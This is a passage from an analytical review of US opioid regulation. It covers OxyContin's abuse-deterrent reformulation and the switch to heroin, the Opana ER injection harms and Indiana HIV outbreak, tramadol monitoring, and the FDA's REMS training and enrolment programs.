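Drug investigators' reports of OxyContin being diverted to illegal use were also 75 percent lower at the end of the three years. Coplan and Chilcoat argue that other policies cannot account for these declines, because prescription monitoring programs and pill-mill closures affected all opioids, whereas abuse of OxyContin fell sooner and further than abuse of most others. The number of OxyContin prescriptions fell only slightly, and Coplan and Chilcoat still found reductions of 34 to 60 percent when they divided by prescriptions instead of population.

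Non-oral abuse declined more than oral abuse, as one would expect if the tablet worked. The decline in oral abuse is harder to explain. The new tablet does hinder chewing, which counts as oral abuse, but a tablet swallowed whole releases its opioid just as before. The tablet alone is unlikely to have cut oral abuse by half in the poison-center data. Some of that decline probably came from the general trend away from prescription opioids, or from OxyContin losing its reputation among people who misuse drugs, either of which would also have reduced snorting and injecting.

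The required poison-center study supports this suspicion. It found an immediate drop of at most 28 percent, about half the three-year average that the Purdue employees reported. A longer period after the reformulation leaves more time for other causes to affect the result. Florida also cracked down on pill mills in 2010 and 2011, which contradicts the employees' claim that no other intervention came soon after the new tablet.

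The new tablet very likely reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, since these fell more than oral abuse did and more than they fell for most other opioids. The exact size of the decline is uncertain, and 52 percent is the top of the range in the best of the required studies.

### What former OxyContin users did next

Whether lower abuse of one product saves lives depends on what people use instead. Early evidence came from surveys of people in treatment for opioid addiction. Cicero and Ellis (2015) found that this group used less OxyContin and more heroin after 2010. Of 153 people who had used OxyContin and were asked how they responded to the new tablet, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of those, or about 35 people, had turned to heroin. A smaller number had moved to other opioids, mainly other forms of oxycodone. Only 3 percent of the 153 said they had stopped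 abusing drugs.

This survey shows that some people switched and that they linked the switch to the tablet. It can't show how many people switched nationally, because the sample was small and consisted of people in treatment for drug use. People who lost interest in OxyContin were less likely to be included.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tried to measure the national effect of reformulating OxyContin. Deaths involving heroin were fairly stable from 1999 to 2010, then rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people by 2014. The tablet changed in every state at once, so there was no unaffected group of states for comparison. Instead, they compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, since removing the old tablet could have little effect where few people had misused it.

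In simplified form, the regression is

D(s,t) = a(s) + g(t) + b(t) × M(s) + controls + error

where D is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M is the percentage of the state's population that misused OxyContin before the reformulation. The term a(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a long-established heroin market. The term g(t) accounts for anything that changed equally everywhere in a given year. That leaves b(t), which measures how much more heroin deaths had risen or fallen in high-misuse states than in low-misuse states, compared with a base year. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, b should be close to zero before 2010 and rise afterward.

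Alpert and colleagues found that after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest, which were also the states where misuse fell most. Before 2010, heroin deaths had almost the same level and trend in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. The two groups diverged in the year after the reformulation. For each percentage point by which the reformulation reduced OxyContin misuse, they estimated 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

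They also estimated that the reformulation might explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the difference between states. The method removes any change that affected all states equally, so estimating a national total requires assuming that the relationship found between states holds across the whole country.

Their most important result for judging the safeguard is that the reformulation had no net effect on total overdose deaths. Deaths from other opioids did not clearly fall more in the states with the most OxyContin misuse.

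### The break in August 2010

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used a structural break test, which estimates from the data when a trend changed, rather than assuming the date. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths grew more in areas where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the change.

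Bloomberg's *Reformulated OxyContin may not have saved any lives* (2018) describes a study in which researchers concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the reformulation prevented. They found no change in law enforcement or other outside event that could reasonably account for the break in the trend. They compared the result to economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that car safety devices had saved few lives because people responded by driving more recklessly.

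The comparison with cars is imperfect. In Peltzman's account, drivers took more risk because their cars had become safer, while people who switched to heroin wanted an effect that the new tablet no longer gave them. They moved from OxyContin tablets, which contained the dose printed on them, to a drug of unknown strength from an illegal market.

### Other explanations for the heroin deaths

Pill-mill closures could have produced the same pattern, because they also cut off people who misused prescription opioids. Florida had the best-known crackdown, so Alpert and colleagues repeated their analysis without Florida and got similar results. The results also changed little when they adjusted for when states introduced prescription monitoring programs, which let doctors see what other opioids a patient has received.

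A further check is more persuasive because it addresses many policies at once. Only earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted which states had larger rises in heroin deaths. Monitoring programs and clinic closures affect all prescription painkillers, so if they had caused the rise, deaths should have risen most in states with a lot of painkiller misuse of any kind.

Heroin supply is a more serious alternative explanation for the rise in heroin deaths. In a 2016 review, Compton and colleagues argued that the reformulation was not the main driver of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had started to rise earlier. Alpert and colleagues also found a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007. But an existing upward trend doesn't explain why deaths suddenly rose much faster after 2010, or why they did so mainly in states with high OxyContin misuse. Cheap, available heroin probably enabled people to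 switch from OxyContin more than it raised deaths independently, which fits the finding that deaths grew most where heroin was already common. However, if heroin suppliers expanded faster in those same places for unrelated reasons, the studies would overestimate the number of deaths caused by the reformulation.

Fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, cannot explain the initial break because its main wave of deaths began around 2013, but it makes later years hard to interpret.

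However, Wolff and colleagues (2020) at the FDA found no evidence that the reformulation increased heroin use or heroin use disorder, according to Brillient Corporation. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Deaths can rise without many new heroin users if people who already took both drugs start taking more heroin. Surveys can also miss people with severe addictions. The FDA's advisers considered the conflicting research in 2020 and agreed that the reformulation had probably led people to switch to heroin and other opioids, though they thought this would be hard to prove.

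In 1982 the manufacturer of Talwin, another opioid painkiller, added a substance that blocks the drug's effects when someone injects it. Misuse fell sharply, and officials considered the change a success. But DiMario and colleagues note that cheaper heroin was becoming widely available in the same decade, so it is unclear how much of the decline the new formula caused.

### The longer run

The effects might have become more favorable over time. People already addicted to OxyContin had a strong reason to look for a replacement, but someone who had never snorted a painkiller might now never start. Alpert herself told the American Economic Association that the tablet could send existing users to heroin in the short run and still reduce new cases of abuse later.

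Some evidence suggests that reformulating OxyContin increased overdose deaths overall, rather than leaving them unchanged. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the comparison between states to later years. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and in deaths involving cocaine. Powell and Pacula argue that the reformulation helped illegal drug markets grow, and that fentanyl then reached more people through those markets. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a longer causal chain than the one from OxyContin to heroin. With each additional year, it also becomes more likely that something else in those states affected the number of deaths.

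Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates*, applied the same method to data from 2001 to 2019 to look for harms other than overdose. In their preferred model, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 116 more drug arrests per 100,000 people in 2012 and 144 more in 2015, compared with an average of 477 before the reformulation. The increase was concentrated among people aged 40 to 64. Car thefts also rose more in high-misuse states from 2016 onward. They found no significant effect on property crime as a whole, child maltreatment, or food pantry use.

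These findings are much weaker than those on heroin. One percentage point is a very large difference, given that the average misuse rate was only 0.57 percent. The estimates for drug arrests are significant only at the loosest conventional level, and a narrower measure covering possession and sales showed no significant effect in the same model. The car-theft result looks doubtful. As a check, Zhao and Sun ran the model as if the reformulation had happened in 2006. It estimated 146 additional thefts per 100,000 people in the fifth year after that false date, twice its estimate for the fifth year after the real reformulation, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The drug-arrest result passed the same check, with estimates close to zero.

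### Australia and Canada

A reformulated OxyContin was introduced in Australia in April 2014. *Effect of a potentially tamper-resistant oxycodone formulation on opioid use and harm* (Larance et al., 2018) followed about 600 people who regularly tampered with prescription opioids, and also examined national data. Tampering fell in this group without a clear shift to heroin, but opioid use and harm in the wider population did not change.

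In Australia, the targeted behavior declined but overall harm did not, which is consistent with the American votes of 2020. The Australian result differs on heroin, which suggests that the tablet did not make the switch to heroin inevitable. How people respond depends on which other drugs they can get and what they were already using.

In Canada, the argument was over whether the law should require deterrents. Purdue replaced OxyContin there with a deterrent version, OxyNEO, in February 2012, two years later than in the United States and just as OxyContin's patent was expiring. Unlike the FDA, the Canadian authorities allowed generic copies of the original. Six companies began making them, so people who disliked the new tablet could look for a generic version of the old one.

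Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, traced the debate that followed through parliamentary records. At House of Commons hearings in 2013 and 2014, nine witnesses supported abuse-deterrent formulations, five were skeptical and four had mixed views. The House committee asked the health ministry to consider the formulations' merits, while a Senate committee recommended requiring them for all prescription opioids with abuse potential. The government proposed regulations for oxycodone in 2015 but dropped them in 2016, and a private member's bill with a similar aim failed the following year.

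Supporters of a mandate said it would protect patients and make it harder for criminals to turn medicines into street drugs. They had a point about consistency, since a deterrent does little if an ordinary version of the same drug is still available. Opponents replied that most opioid deaths and treatment admissions in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting tablets. A mandate would therefore have left most of the problem untouched, while possibly pushing some people toward the illegal market. Opponents also distrusted Purdue, the main beneficiary, whose Canadian brochures described OxyNEO as "far safer" while noting in small print that the clinical significance of the results had not been established.

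The American evidence supports the opponents on overdose deaths. It also suggests that a mandate covering every prescription opioid would not have solved the substitution problem, because most of the people in Cicero and Ellis's survey who replaced OxyContin switched to heroin, which the mandate would not have covered.

### What deterrents cost

Abuse-deterrent opioids cost more than ordinary ones, and every patient who takes them bears the extra cost, including the large majority who would never have tampered with a tablet. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues cite a five- to fifteen-fold increase in costs to Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, between 2010 and 2012. They attribute the increase to a mandate, but the United States never required manufacturers to use deterrents, so it must have come from the replacement of particular products.

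By 2018, five US states had laws requiring insurers to cover abuse-deterrent opioids, and legislators had proposed similar laws in 15 others, according to a research brief by Evans and colleagues. But few patients received these drugs. According to figures in Wolfe's testimony, they made up about 2 percent of opioid prescriptions in both 2011 (5.6 million of 258 million) and 2019 (2.7 million of 154 million). With so small a share of the market, even a very good deterrent could not have changed national opioid abuse much.

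The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US nonprofit that assesses the value of medical treatments, estimated in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations of Opioids* (2017) that giving chronic pain patients deterrent opioids instead of ordinary extended-release ones would cost roughly $230,000 for each new case of abuse prevented over five years. The estimate assumes that patients on deterrent opioids are less likely to begin abusing them by any route. In 2020, 26 of the FDA's 28 advisers found that Purdue's studies had not shown a reduction in overall abuse for OxyContin, the deterrent opioid with the most data. If the true reduction is smaller than assumed, each prevented case costs more.

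## Did surveillance after approval catch failures in time?

The FDA relies on monitoring after launch to learn whether its premarket predictions were right. With opioids, it sometimes issued warnings quickly, but it took years to act. In October 2012 the FDA warned the public about people injecting Opana ER, a painkiller that had gone on sale as a crush-resistant tablet eight months earlier. It did not ask the manufacturer to stop selling the tablet until June 2017. By then, people injecting the same opioid had spread HIV through a rural county in Indiana.

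| Case | First signal | Confirmation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opana ER: harm from injecting | August 2012: a doctor reports three cases of a rare blood disorder | October 2012 for the blood disorder; early 2015 for HIV | June 2017: FDA asks for the drug's removal |
| Tramadol: abuse of an opioid sold without special controls | 1995–1996: first reports of abuse | 2010: federal health officials recommend controls | August 2014: tramadol becomes a controlled substance |
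| Long-term opioid use: addiction and overdose | 2012: FDA reviews the published research | 2025: required studies report | 2025: FDA orders the estimates added to labels |

### How the monitoring works

People who abuse drugs usually hide it, so researchers look for events that reveal it, such as an arrest, a medical emergency or admission to treatment. One of the main American surveillance systems is RADARS, based at Denver Health, a public hospital system in Colorado. Its director described how it works in a submission to the FDA (Dart, 2013, in *Abuse Deterrent Formulations of Prescription Opioid Analgesics*).

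Poison centers take calls from people who feel ill or worry about a drug they have taken, and staff record the product and how the person took it. These calls reveal sudden harm quickly, but not abuse that causes no emergency. Treatment centers ask new patients which drugs they abused in the past month. Their answers cover people with serious addictions but reflect changes late. After OxyContin was reformulated, the decline in abuse took about six months to show up.

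RADARS also collects cases from police drug investigators, surveys college students, and records what people say they paid for pills on the street. If a new tablet sells for less than the old one, buyers probably want it less, although a glut of pills would also lower the price.

Researchers then calculate two rates. Cases per 100,000 residents measure the burden on the population. Cases per 1,000 people who filled a prescription measure abuse relative to how widely doctors prescribe the drug. The two rates can move in opposite directions. After the Opana ER reformulation, the number of people filling prescriptions fell by 31 percent. Reports of Opana ER abuse from treatment centers fell by 20 percent per resident but rose by 21 percent per patient. Neither change in the abuse rate was statistically significant, but the per-patient rate for other opioids fell by 15 percent, and the difference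 between the two per-patient trends was significant.

Drug manufacturers pay for RADARS through subscriptions. Their contracts give them no access to the data and no say over the analysis or publication, and Dart states that no manufacturer took part in the 2013 analysis. But the separation was incomplete. Dart's reference list includes a then-forthcoming paper on OxyContin that he wrote with Coplan and Chilcoat, the two Purdue employees who later made the case for the reformulated tablet.

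Dart reported in March 2013 that abuse of Opana ER had fallen. Poison-center cases per resident were down 68 percent and police diversion cases 56 percent. The reformulated tablet's street price was 27 percent below the original's, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. He concluded that the reformulated versions of both OxyContin and Opana ER were safer than the originals. By then, doctors in Tennessee had found people seriously ill after injecting the new Opana ER.

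### The first signal from Tennessee

Opana ER is a slow-release form of oxymorphone, a strong opioid. Its manufacturer, Endo Pharmaceuticals, applied in 2010 to sell a crush-resistant version. The FDA rejected the application in January 2011, warning that people could still abuse the tablet by swallowing or injecting it, and possibly by snorting it. The agency approved the tablet in December 2011, judging that the benefits outweighed the risks, but without a label describing it as abuse-deterrent. The new version reached the market in February 2012.

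On August 13, 2012, a kidney specialist told the Tennessee health department about three patients with an illness resembling thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels and patients lose platelets and red blood cells. The disorder normally affects about one person in 100,000 a year. All three patients injected drugs and lived in the same rural county.

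The state's investigation is described by Marder, Kirschke and colleagues (2013), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse*. By the end of October, investigators had found 15 cases, none fatal, the earliest from April. They compared these patients with 28 people at a methadone clinic who had also injected drugs recently. Fourteen of the 15 patients had injected the new Opana ER, against eight of the 28 in the comparison group. The odds of having injected it were thus 14 to 1 among the patients and 8 to 20 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of

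(14 / 1) ÷ (8 / 20) = 35.

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 312, though even the lower end is a strong association.

The deterrent itself may have caused the illness, but nobody had studied what happened when people injected the new formulation. The new tablet contained polyethylene oxide, and in one study rats injected with this polymer lost platelets. But investigators knew of no cases of the illness among people who injected the reformulated OxyContin, in which Purdue used the same polymer, so Marder and colleagues could not say which ingredient was responsible.

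This part of the response was fast. Tennessee alerted other health departments ten days after the specialist's report, and the FDA warned the public on October 11, less than two months after the report. But the signal came from one observant doctor. RADARS was poorly suited to detecting the blood disorder, and Dart's submission mentioned it only as a possible reason why people might be abusing Opana ER less.

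### From snorting to injecting

*Thrombotic Microangiopathy Secondary to Intravenous Abuse of Opana® ER*, a report on two later patients, explains that the new tablet was much harder to snort but that people could still inject it. People who snorted Opana ER could therefore stop, change drugs, or switch to injecting, which carries a greater risk of infection. A deterrent can reduce the number of people who abuse a drug and still increase the total harm if enough of the remaining users switch to a more harmful way of taking it.

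RADARS could easily miss such a change. Dart's analysis counted snorting and injecting together as non-oral abuse, so a person who moved from one to the other would not have changed the total. Poison-center cases of non-oral Opana ER abuse fell by 71 percent, the same as oral cases. After the reformulation, the non-oral rate was 0.003 per 100,000 residents, or about nine cases every three months in the whole United States, which is too few to reveal a cluster of people injecting in one county.

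The FDA had other evidence by May 2013, when it refused a petition from Endo to keep out generic copies of the original Opana ER. Endo had sought the kind of ruling that Purdue won for OxyContin that April. The FDA refused because people could still readily prepare the new tablet for injection. According to Brillient Corporation, the agency also noted that one study pointed to the "troubling possibility" that injection made up a larger share of Opana ER abuse than before, and a rising one.

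The agency thus recognized the main danger almost two years before the HIV outbreak was discovered. It was fair to call the data preliminary and inconclusive, and right to refuse Endo a deterrent claim. However, it left the tablet on sale without any new restriction aimed at injection.

### The outbreak in Scott County

In January 2015, Indiana health officials began investigating 11 new HIV infections in Scott County, a rural area that had reported only five from 2004 through 2013, according to NEJM Journal Watch. By April 21 they had diagnosed 135 people, about 3 percent of a community of 4,200. Conrad, Bradley and colleagues (2015) found in *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* that all 108 people who admitted injecting drugs named oxymorphone as their drug of choice. They injected between four and 15 times a day, often with shared syringes,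 and sometimes three generations of a family injected together.

The fullest investigation is by Peters, Pontones and colleagues (2016), in *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana, 2014–2015*. They concluded that injecting extended-release oxymorphone within one network of people had led to the introduction and rapid spread of HIV. The more often infected people named someone as a syringe-sharing partner, the higher that person's risk. MDedge's *Indiana HIV outbreak linked to injection use of oxymorphone* reports 181 infections by November 1, 2015. Of those infected, 159 had injected extended-release oxymorphone in the previous year, and about nine in ten also had hepatitis C.

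Evidence presented to the FDA's advisers in 2017 helps explain why this drug led to so much sharing. Oxymorphone is very potent when injected, but its effect wears off quickly, so people inject often. The tablets were also expensive, which gave people a reason to share them.

The sources disagree about which tablets people in Scott County injected. The FDA attributed the outbreak to the reformulated Opana ER. But Conrad and colleagues reported during the outbreak that people most often used 40-milligram tablets that were not designed to resist crushing. These could have been generic copies of the original Opana ER, which were on sale in the United States by 2013. The FDA let them stay on the market when it refused Endo's petition. Peters and colleagues refer only to extended-release oxymorphone in their conclusion, a term that covers both the reformulated tablets and the generics.

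If Conrad and colleagues are right, Scott County is weak evidence that the deterrent drove people to inject, and instead shows the danger of leaving an easily abused version on sale beside a resistant one. The evidence from Tennessee does not have this problem, because investigators there asked specifically about the reformulated tablet. The FDA's review also found a significant shift from snorting to injecting after the reformulation. There is therefore good evidence that the deterrent changed how people abused Opana ER, but not for how much of the HIV outbreak it caused.

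### Would a faster local response have prevented it?

Gregg Gonsalves and Forrest Crawford of Yale argue that most of the infections were preventable regardless of which tablet people were injecting. They simulated the outbreak using public data and varied the date of the health response. The Nation's *Mike Pence Is Still to Blame for an HIV Outbreak in Indiana* quotes their estimates that a response on January 1, 2013, could have held the outbreak to 56 infections or fewer, instead of 215, and a response on April 1, 2011, to ten or fewer. The actual response, in March 2015, came after the epidemic had peaked and probably had little effect on its course, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

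Local services were weak. The only HIV testing provider in southeastern Indiana had closed in 2013 after funding cuts. *Harm reduction in the USA*, a research review, notes that syringe exchange, which gives people clean needles, was illegal in the state when the outbreak began. Governor Mike Pence temporarily allowed it when he declared a public health emergency on March 26, 2015, two months after the investigation started.

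The earlier dates in the simulation, in 2011 and 2013, came before anyone knew about an HIV outbreak, and in April 2011 the reformulated Opana ER was not yet on sale. The estimates for those dates therefore show the value of having testing and clean needles in place before an outbreak, more than the value of reacting quickly to one. They also depend on those services working as well in practice as in the simulation.

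January 2013 is a more realistic date for a response. Three months earlier, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had warned about injecting Opana ER. Of the 15 Tennessee patients, 12 had evidence of hepatitis C, which, like HIV, spreads through shared needles. None had HIV, so there was still time to act. But the warnings concerned a blood disorder in another state, and the agencies asked doctors to look for more cases of that disorder. A county health official in Indiana would have had to infer that HIV might come next.

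Gonsalves and Crawford make a strong case for what would have limited the outbreak, but their argument does not settle whether the tablet should have stayed on the market. Clean needles would have prevented many infections, but not overdoses or the blood disorder. A regulator also cannot assume that every county where people misuse a drug has good health services.

### From outbreak to removal

The FDA did not bring Opana ER before its outside advisers until March 2017, two years after the emergency declaration. The advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The minority argued that the drug was still an important option for patients who took it as prescribed. Nearly all the advisers wanted some limit on its use, even those who would have kept it on sale.

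On June 8 the agency asked Endo to withdraw the tablet, and said it would begin formal proceedings if the company refused. FDA (2017) described this as the first time it had moved to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the consequences of abuse. Endo replied that the request did not cast doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness "when taken as prescribed" (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market*). Most of the evidence was consistent with this, since the harm fell mainly on people who injected the drug. Endo soon agreed to stop selling it, and the FDA formally ended the approval in December 2020.

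Removals of this kind are rare. Brennan cites a review that counted 149 drug withdrawals between 2006 and 2015, only nine of them for safety or effectiveness. For Opana ER, almost four years and ten months passed between the kidney specialist's report and the removal request. Part of that time was spent gathering better evidence about injection. The two years after the outbreak are harder to justify, because the link between HIV and injected oxymorphone was clear by spring 2015.

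### Tramadol and its steering committee

Tramadol, a relatively weak opioid painkiller, went on sale in the United States in 1995. Most opioids are controlled substances, so federal law limits how doctors prescribe and pharmacies handle them. Tramadol had shown little sign of abuse in Europe, so the FDA let it be sold without these controls. As a condition, an independent steering committee funded by the manufacturer had to monitor abuse and recommend controls if the rate passed a set threshold.

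The committee collected cases from a network of addiction specialists and from reports to the FDA, then divided the number of cases by the estimated number of patients taking tramadol. In 1999 it reported that abuse had peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients in the first 18 months and later fallen below one. Almost all the cases involved people with a history of drug abuse. The committee concluded that the drug did not need controls.

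This arrangement was more careful than OxyContin's in the same year, but it had two weaknesses. Specialists could report only the people they saw, so the true rate was higher by an unknown amount. The rate was also measured per patient, so it could stay the same while total cases grew. At one case per 100,000 patients, a million patients produce 10 cases and 20 million produce 200. Tramadol use grew considerably after cheap generic versions arrived in 2002. By federal estimates, emergency visits involving its misuse more than tripled between 2005 and 2011.

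The procedure was also slow once officials were persuaded. The federal health department has to evaluate a drug before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can write a rule to control it. The health department recommended controls on tramadol in 2010, but the DEA didn't propose a rule until 2013. It put tramadol in Schedule IV, a fairly light category, in August 2014. Some states had already imposed their own controls by then.

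The low early figures may well have been accurate, and leaving tramadol uncontrolled in 1995 may have been reasonable. The longer delay came later, when tramadol was cheap and very widely used, and a threshold designed for a new brand-name drug suited it poorly.

### The OxyContin hearing that came five years late

The evidence on OxyContin's deterrent tablet was delayed for a different reason. In October 2014 Purdue applied for a label change that would promote the tablet's benefits, and the FDA scheduled a public meeting of its advisers for July 2015 to examine the company's follow-up studies.

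*Purdue Pulls New OxyContin Application, and Questions Follow* (Fiore, 2015) reported that Purdue withdrew the application one day before FDA staff were due to publish their assessment. The company said it needed to analyze its data further. The FDA canceled the meeting because it was about Purdue's application. A company could therefore prevent a public hearing on its safeguard by withdrawing its request for a better label.

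An FDA spokesman then told Fiore that the studies were voluntary and that the agency had "no authority to enforce" them, although its 2010 letter had made them a condition of approval. Current officials could not explain the contradiction. In 2016 the FDA issued a new letter requiring the studies. The advisers did not meet to discuss them until September 2020.

Meanwhile, the 2013 label kept its deterrent claims. An open discussion in 2015, when there was still time to redesign the research, could have exposed the weaknesses that the advisers complained about in 2020.

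### Twelve years to study long-term use

The FDA also wanted to know how often patients who took opioids for months or years became addicted or overdosed. A 2012 review of published research had found too little evidence on these risks, although it linked higher daily doses to overdose. In 2013 the agency ordered the makers of all extended-release and long-acting opioids to carry out five studies, with the main results due in June 2018. The companies formed a consortium to do the work.

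The timetable slipped partly because researchers first had to learn how to measure the problem. Insurance records do not reliably show whether a patient is addicted, and a patient who takes an extra pill for pain may give much the same answers on a questionnaire as one who takes it to get high. *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape*, a presentation by an FDA official (McAninch, 2025), reports that between 2014 and 2016 the agency consulted outside experts, replaced the original five requirements with 11, and approved detailed plans. Eight of the 11 were supporting studies, mostly to test questionnaires and methods of searching medical records. The main studies did not use all of the resulting measures.

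The Opioid Postmarketing Requirements Consortium's *AADP and DSaRM Advisory Committee Meeting Briefing Document* (2025) describes two main studies. One followed patients starting long-term treatment and estimated how many developed problems within 12 months. The other used health and death records to estimate the risk of overdose over five years.

The FDA's advisers discussed the results in May 2025. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2025) record general agreement that the studies were well conducted but contained little new information. The data on misuse and addiction were five or six years old, and prescribing had changed a great deal since. One adviser thought the overdose rate among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, was notably high at about 4 percent over five years.

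The true risk may be higher still. Patients who become addicted may be more likely to lose their insurance and so disappear from the records. One adviser also pointed out that patients entered the study of misuse and addiction only after they had taken opioids for some time without a fatal overdose, so the study excluded the earliest deaths.

The FDA began changing labels before these studies were finished. It strengthened the warnings on addiction and overdose in 2013, added warnings about combining opioids with sedatives in 2016, and in 2023 required labels to state that the risk of overdose rises with the dose. The studies later supported the 2023 statement, and in July 2025 the agency ordered manufacturers to add the new estimates of addiction and overdose risk. Only a few of its advisers had asked for figures on the label, and several had warned against naming a dose at which the danger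 begins, because doctors or insurers might treat it as a fixed limit.

Those figures are useful to a doctor and patient deciding whether to begin long-term treatment. They would have been far more useful around 2012, when US opioid prescribing peaked. Part of the delay was justified, because a badly measured addiction rate could have misled doctors for years. But a research requirement that produces results 12 years later cannot serve as a safeguard in the meantime.

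### Deciding in advance when to act

Brillient Corporation's external review in 2023 recommended that the FDA consider explaining in advance what would make it reconsider an approved opioid. The agency could publish general guidance on the rates or routes of misuse likely to prompt a review, or ask its advisers to discuss them before a particular drug goes on sale. Some misuse of any opioid is expected, so without an agreed standard, each new report can lead to an argument about whether the level is abnormal. The reviewers thought that with such a standard, the FDA might have brought Opana ER to its advisers sooner.

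The reviewers also found that the FDA had not announced any plan for regular formal reviews of approved opioids, although the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had recommended them in 2017. Fully reviewing every approved opioid would take considerable staff and money, so the reviewers suggested starting with those approved for long-term use. They cited research showing that the agency has more trouble enforcing its requirements once a drug is on the market. This is a reason to set the conditions while the company still needs approval.

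Better triggers would still depend on the data used to set them off. According to the review, national data on opioids arrive late and are often too sparse to give reliable local estimates. Medical records leave out the effects on families, and few sources follow the same people over time. Since 2018 the FDA has developed a model called SOURCE, which simulates how people in the United States move between opioid misuse, addiction, treatment and overdose. It can help officials compare national policies, but it leaves out counterfeit pills and isn't designed to detect an outbreak in a single county.

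The tramadol committee's experience suggests that the choice of what to measure matters as much as having a threshold. For Opana ER, a trigger based on the share of people injecting might have prompted a review in 2013, but one based on total abuse would not have, because poison-center cases were falling.

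## Did prescriber training and patient enrolment limit misuse?

Surveillance detects misuse only after it has begun. The FDA has also tried to prevent misuse by using REMS programs to influence which patients doctors give opioids to. Its program for extended-release and long-acting opioids, such as OxyContin, offered doctors voluntary training. The training reached fewer than half as many doctors as planned, and nobody could show that it reduced harm. A stricter program for fast-acting fentanyl required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enroll. Enrollment probably made fentanyl prescribing safer, but five years in, between a third and just over half of patients, depending on the product, still seemed to lack the opioid tolerance that the label requires.

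Both programs worked through doctors, so most of the evidence is about inappropriate prescribing rather than abuse.

### What each program required

Fast-acting fentanyl comes in lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. It is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved it only for *breakthrough pain*, meaning flare-ups that regular painkillers do not control, in cancer patients who are *opioid-tolerant*. Patients count as tolerant if they have taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent in another opioid, for a week or longer. In anyone else, fast-acting fentanyl can dangerously slow breathing at any dose.

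The requirements below come from *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department.

| | Extended-release opioids (from 2012) | Fast-acting fentanyl (from 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | Could take training | Had to train and enroll, and retrain every two years |
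| Pharmacies | Gave out a safety leaflet with each prescription | Had to train and enroll before dispensing |
| Patients | Received the leaflet | Had to sign an agreement with the prescriber, renewed every two years |
| Companies | Paid for courses, wrote to prescribers, reported to the FDA | Ran enrollment, surveyed participants, reported to the FDA |

Manufacturers ran each program jointly. The fentanyl program began with five drugs from four companies. The opioid training program grew from 16 drugs in 2012 to 67 drugs from 33 companies in 2017.

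### Voluntary training

The companies paid accredited education providers to build courses around core messages from the FDA. By a 2011 estimate, about 320,000 prescribers had recently prescribed an extended-release opioid, and the FDA set targets for training a growing share of that number.

| Time since training began | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
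| 3 years | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| 4 years | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

The total after four years was about 28 percent of the 320,000. The companies said recruiting doctors was much harder than expected, because many other opioid courses had appeared and doctors could not tell which ones belonged to the program.

The program's stated goal was to reduce addiction, overdose and death. In 2015 the companies reported that these harms and prescribing had fallen, but the FDA found that both declines began before the program started. States were also expanding prescription monitoring and doctors were adopting new prescribing standards during the same years, so the agency could not attribute any of the decline to the training. It reached the same conclusion on every later assessment. An academic review by Heyward and colleagues, published in December 2019, had similar findings, according to the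 HHS Office of Inspector General.

In May 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously to make the training mandatory. The agency refused, arguing that a mandate would need an enrollment system like the one for fentanyl but far larger, and that some doctors would stop prescribing rather than join, leaving their patients without pain relief. The scale is a real difficulty, since the fentanyl program had only about 8,000 enrolled prescribers. The auditors suggested a less burdensome option: accepting the opioid courses that most states already required for a medical license.

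In 2018 the FDA extended the program to immediate-release opioids and changed its goal to educating health workers and informing patients. That is much easier to measure than a reduction in overdoses, but the program can now meet its goal without preventing any overdoses.

### Self-attestation

Doctors had to enrol in the fentanyl program to prescribe the drug to outpatients, so the program avoided the problem of low uptake. Its weakness was that it mostly relied on doctors' statements without checking them.

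Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, reconstructed what the companies and the FDA knew from 4,877 pages of documents obtained through a freedom of information request. The form that doctors and patients signed originally included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." After the 12-month assessment, the companies and some enrolled doctors complained that the tolerance requirement restricted doctors' clinical judgment. The FDA changed the statement so that doctors confirmed only that they understood the definition of tolerance. A doctor could then sign truthfully and prescribe fentanyl to a patient who did not meet that definition.

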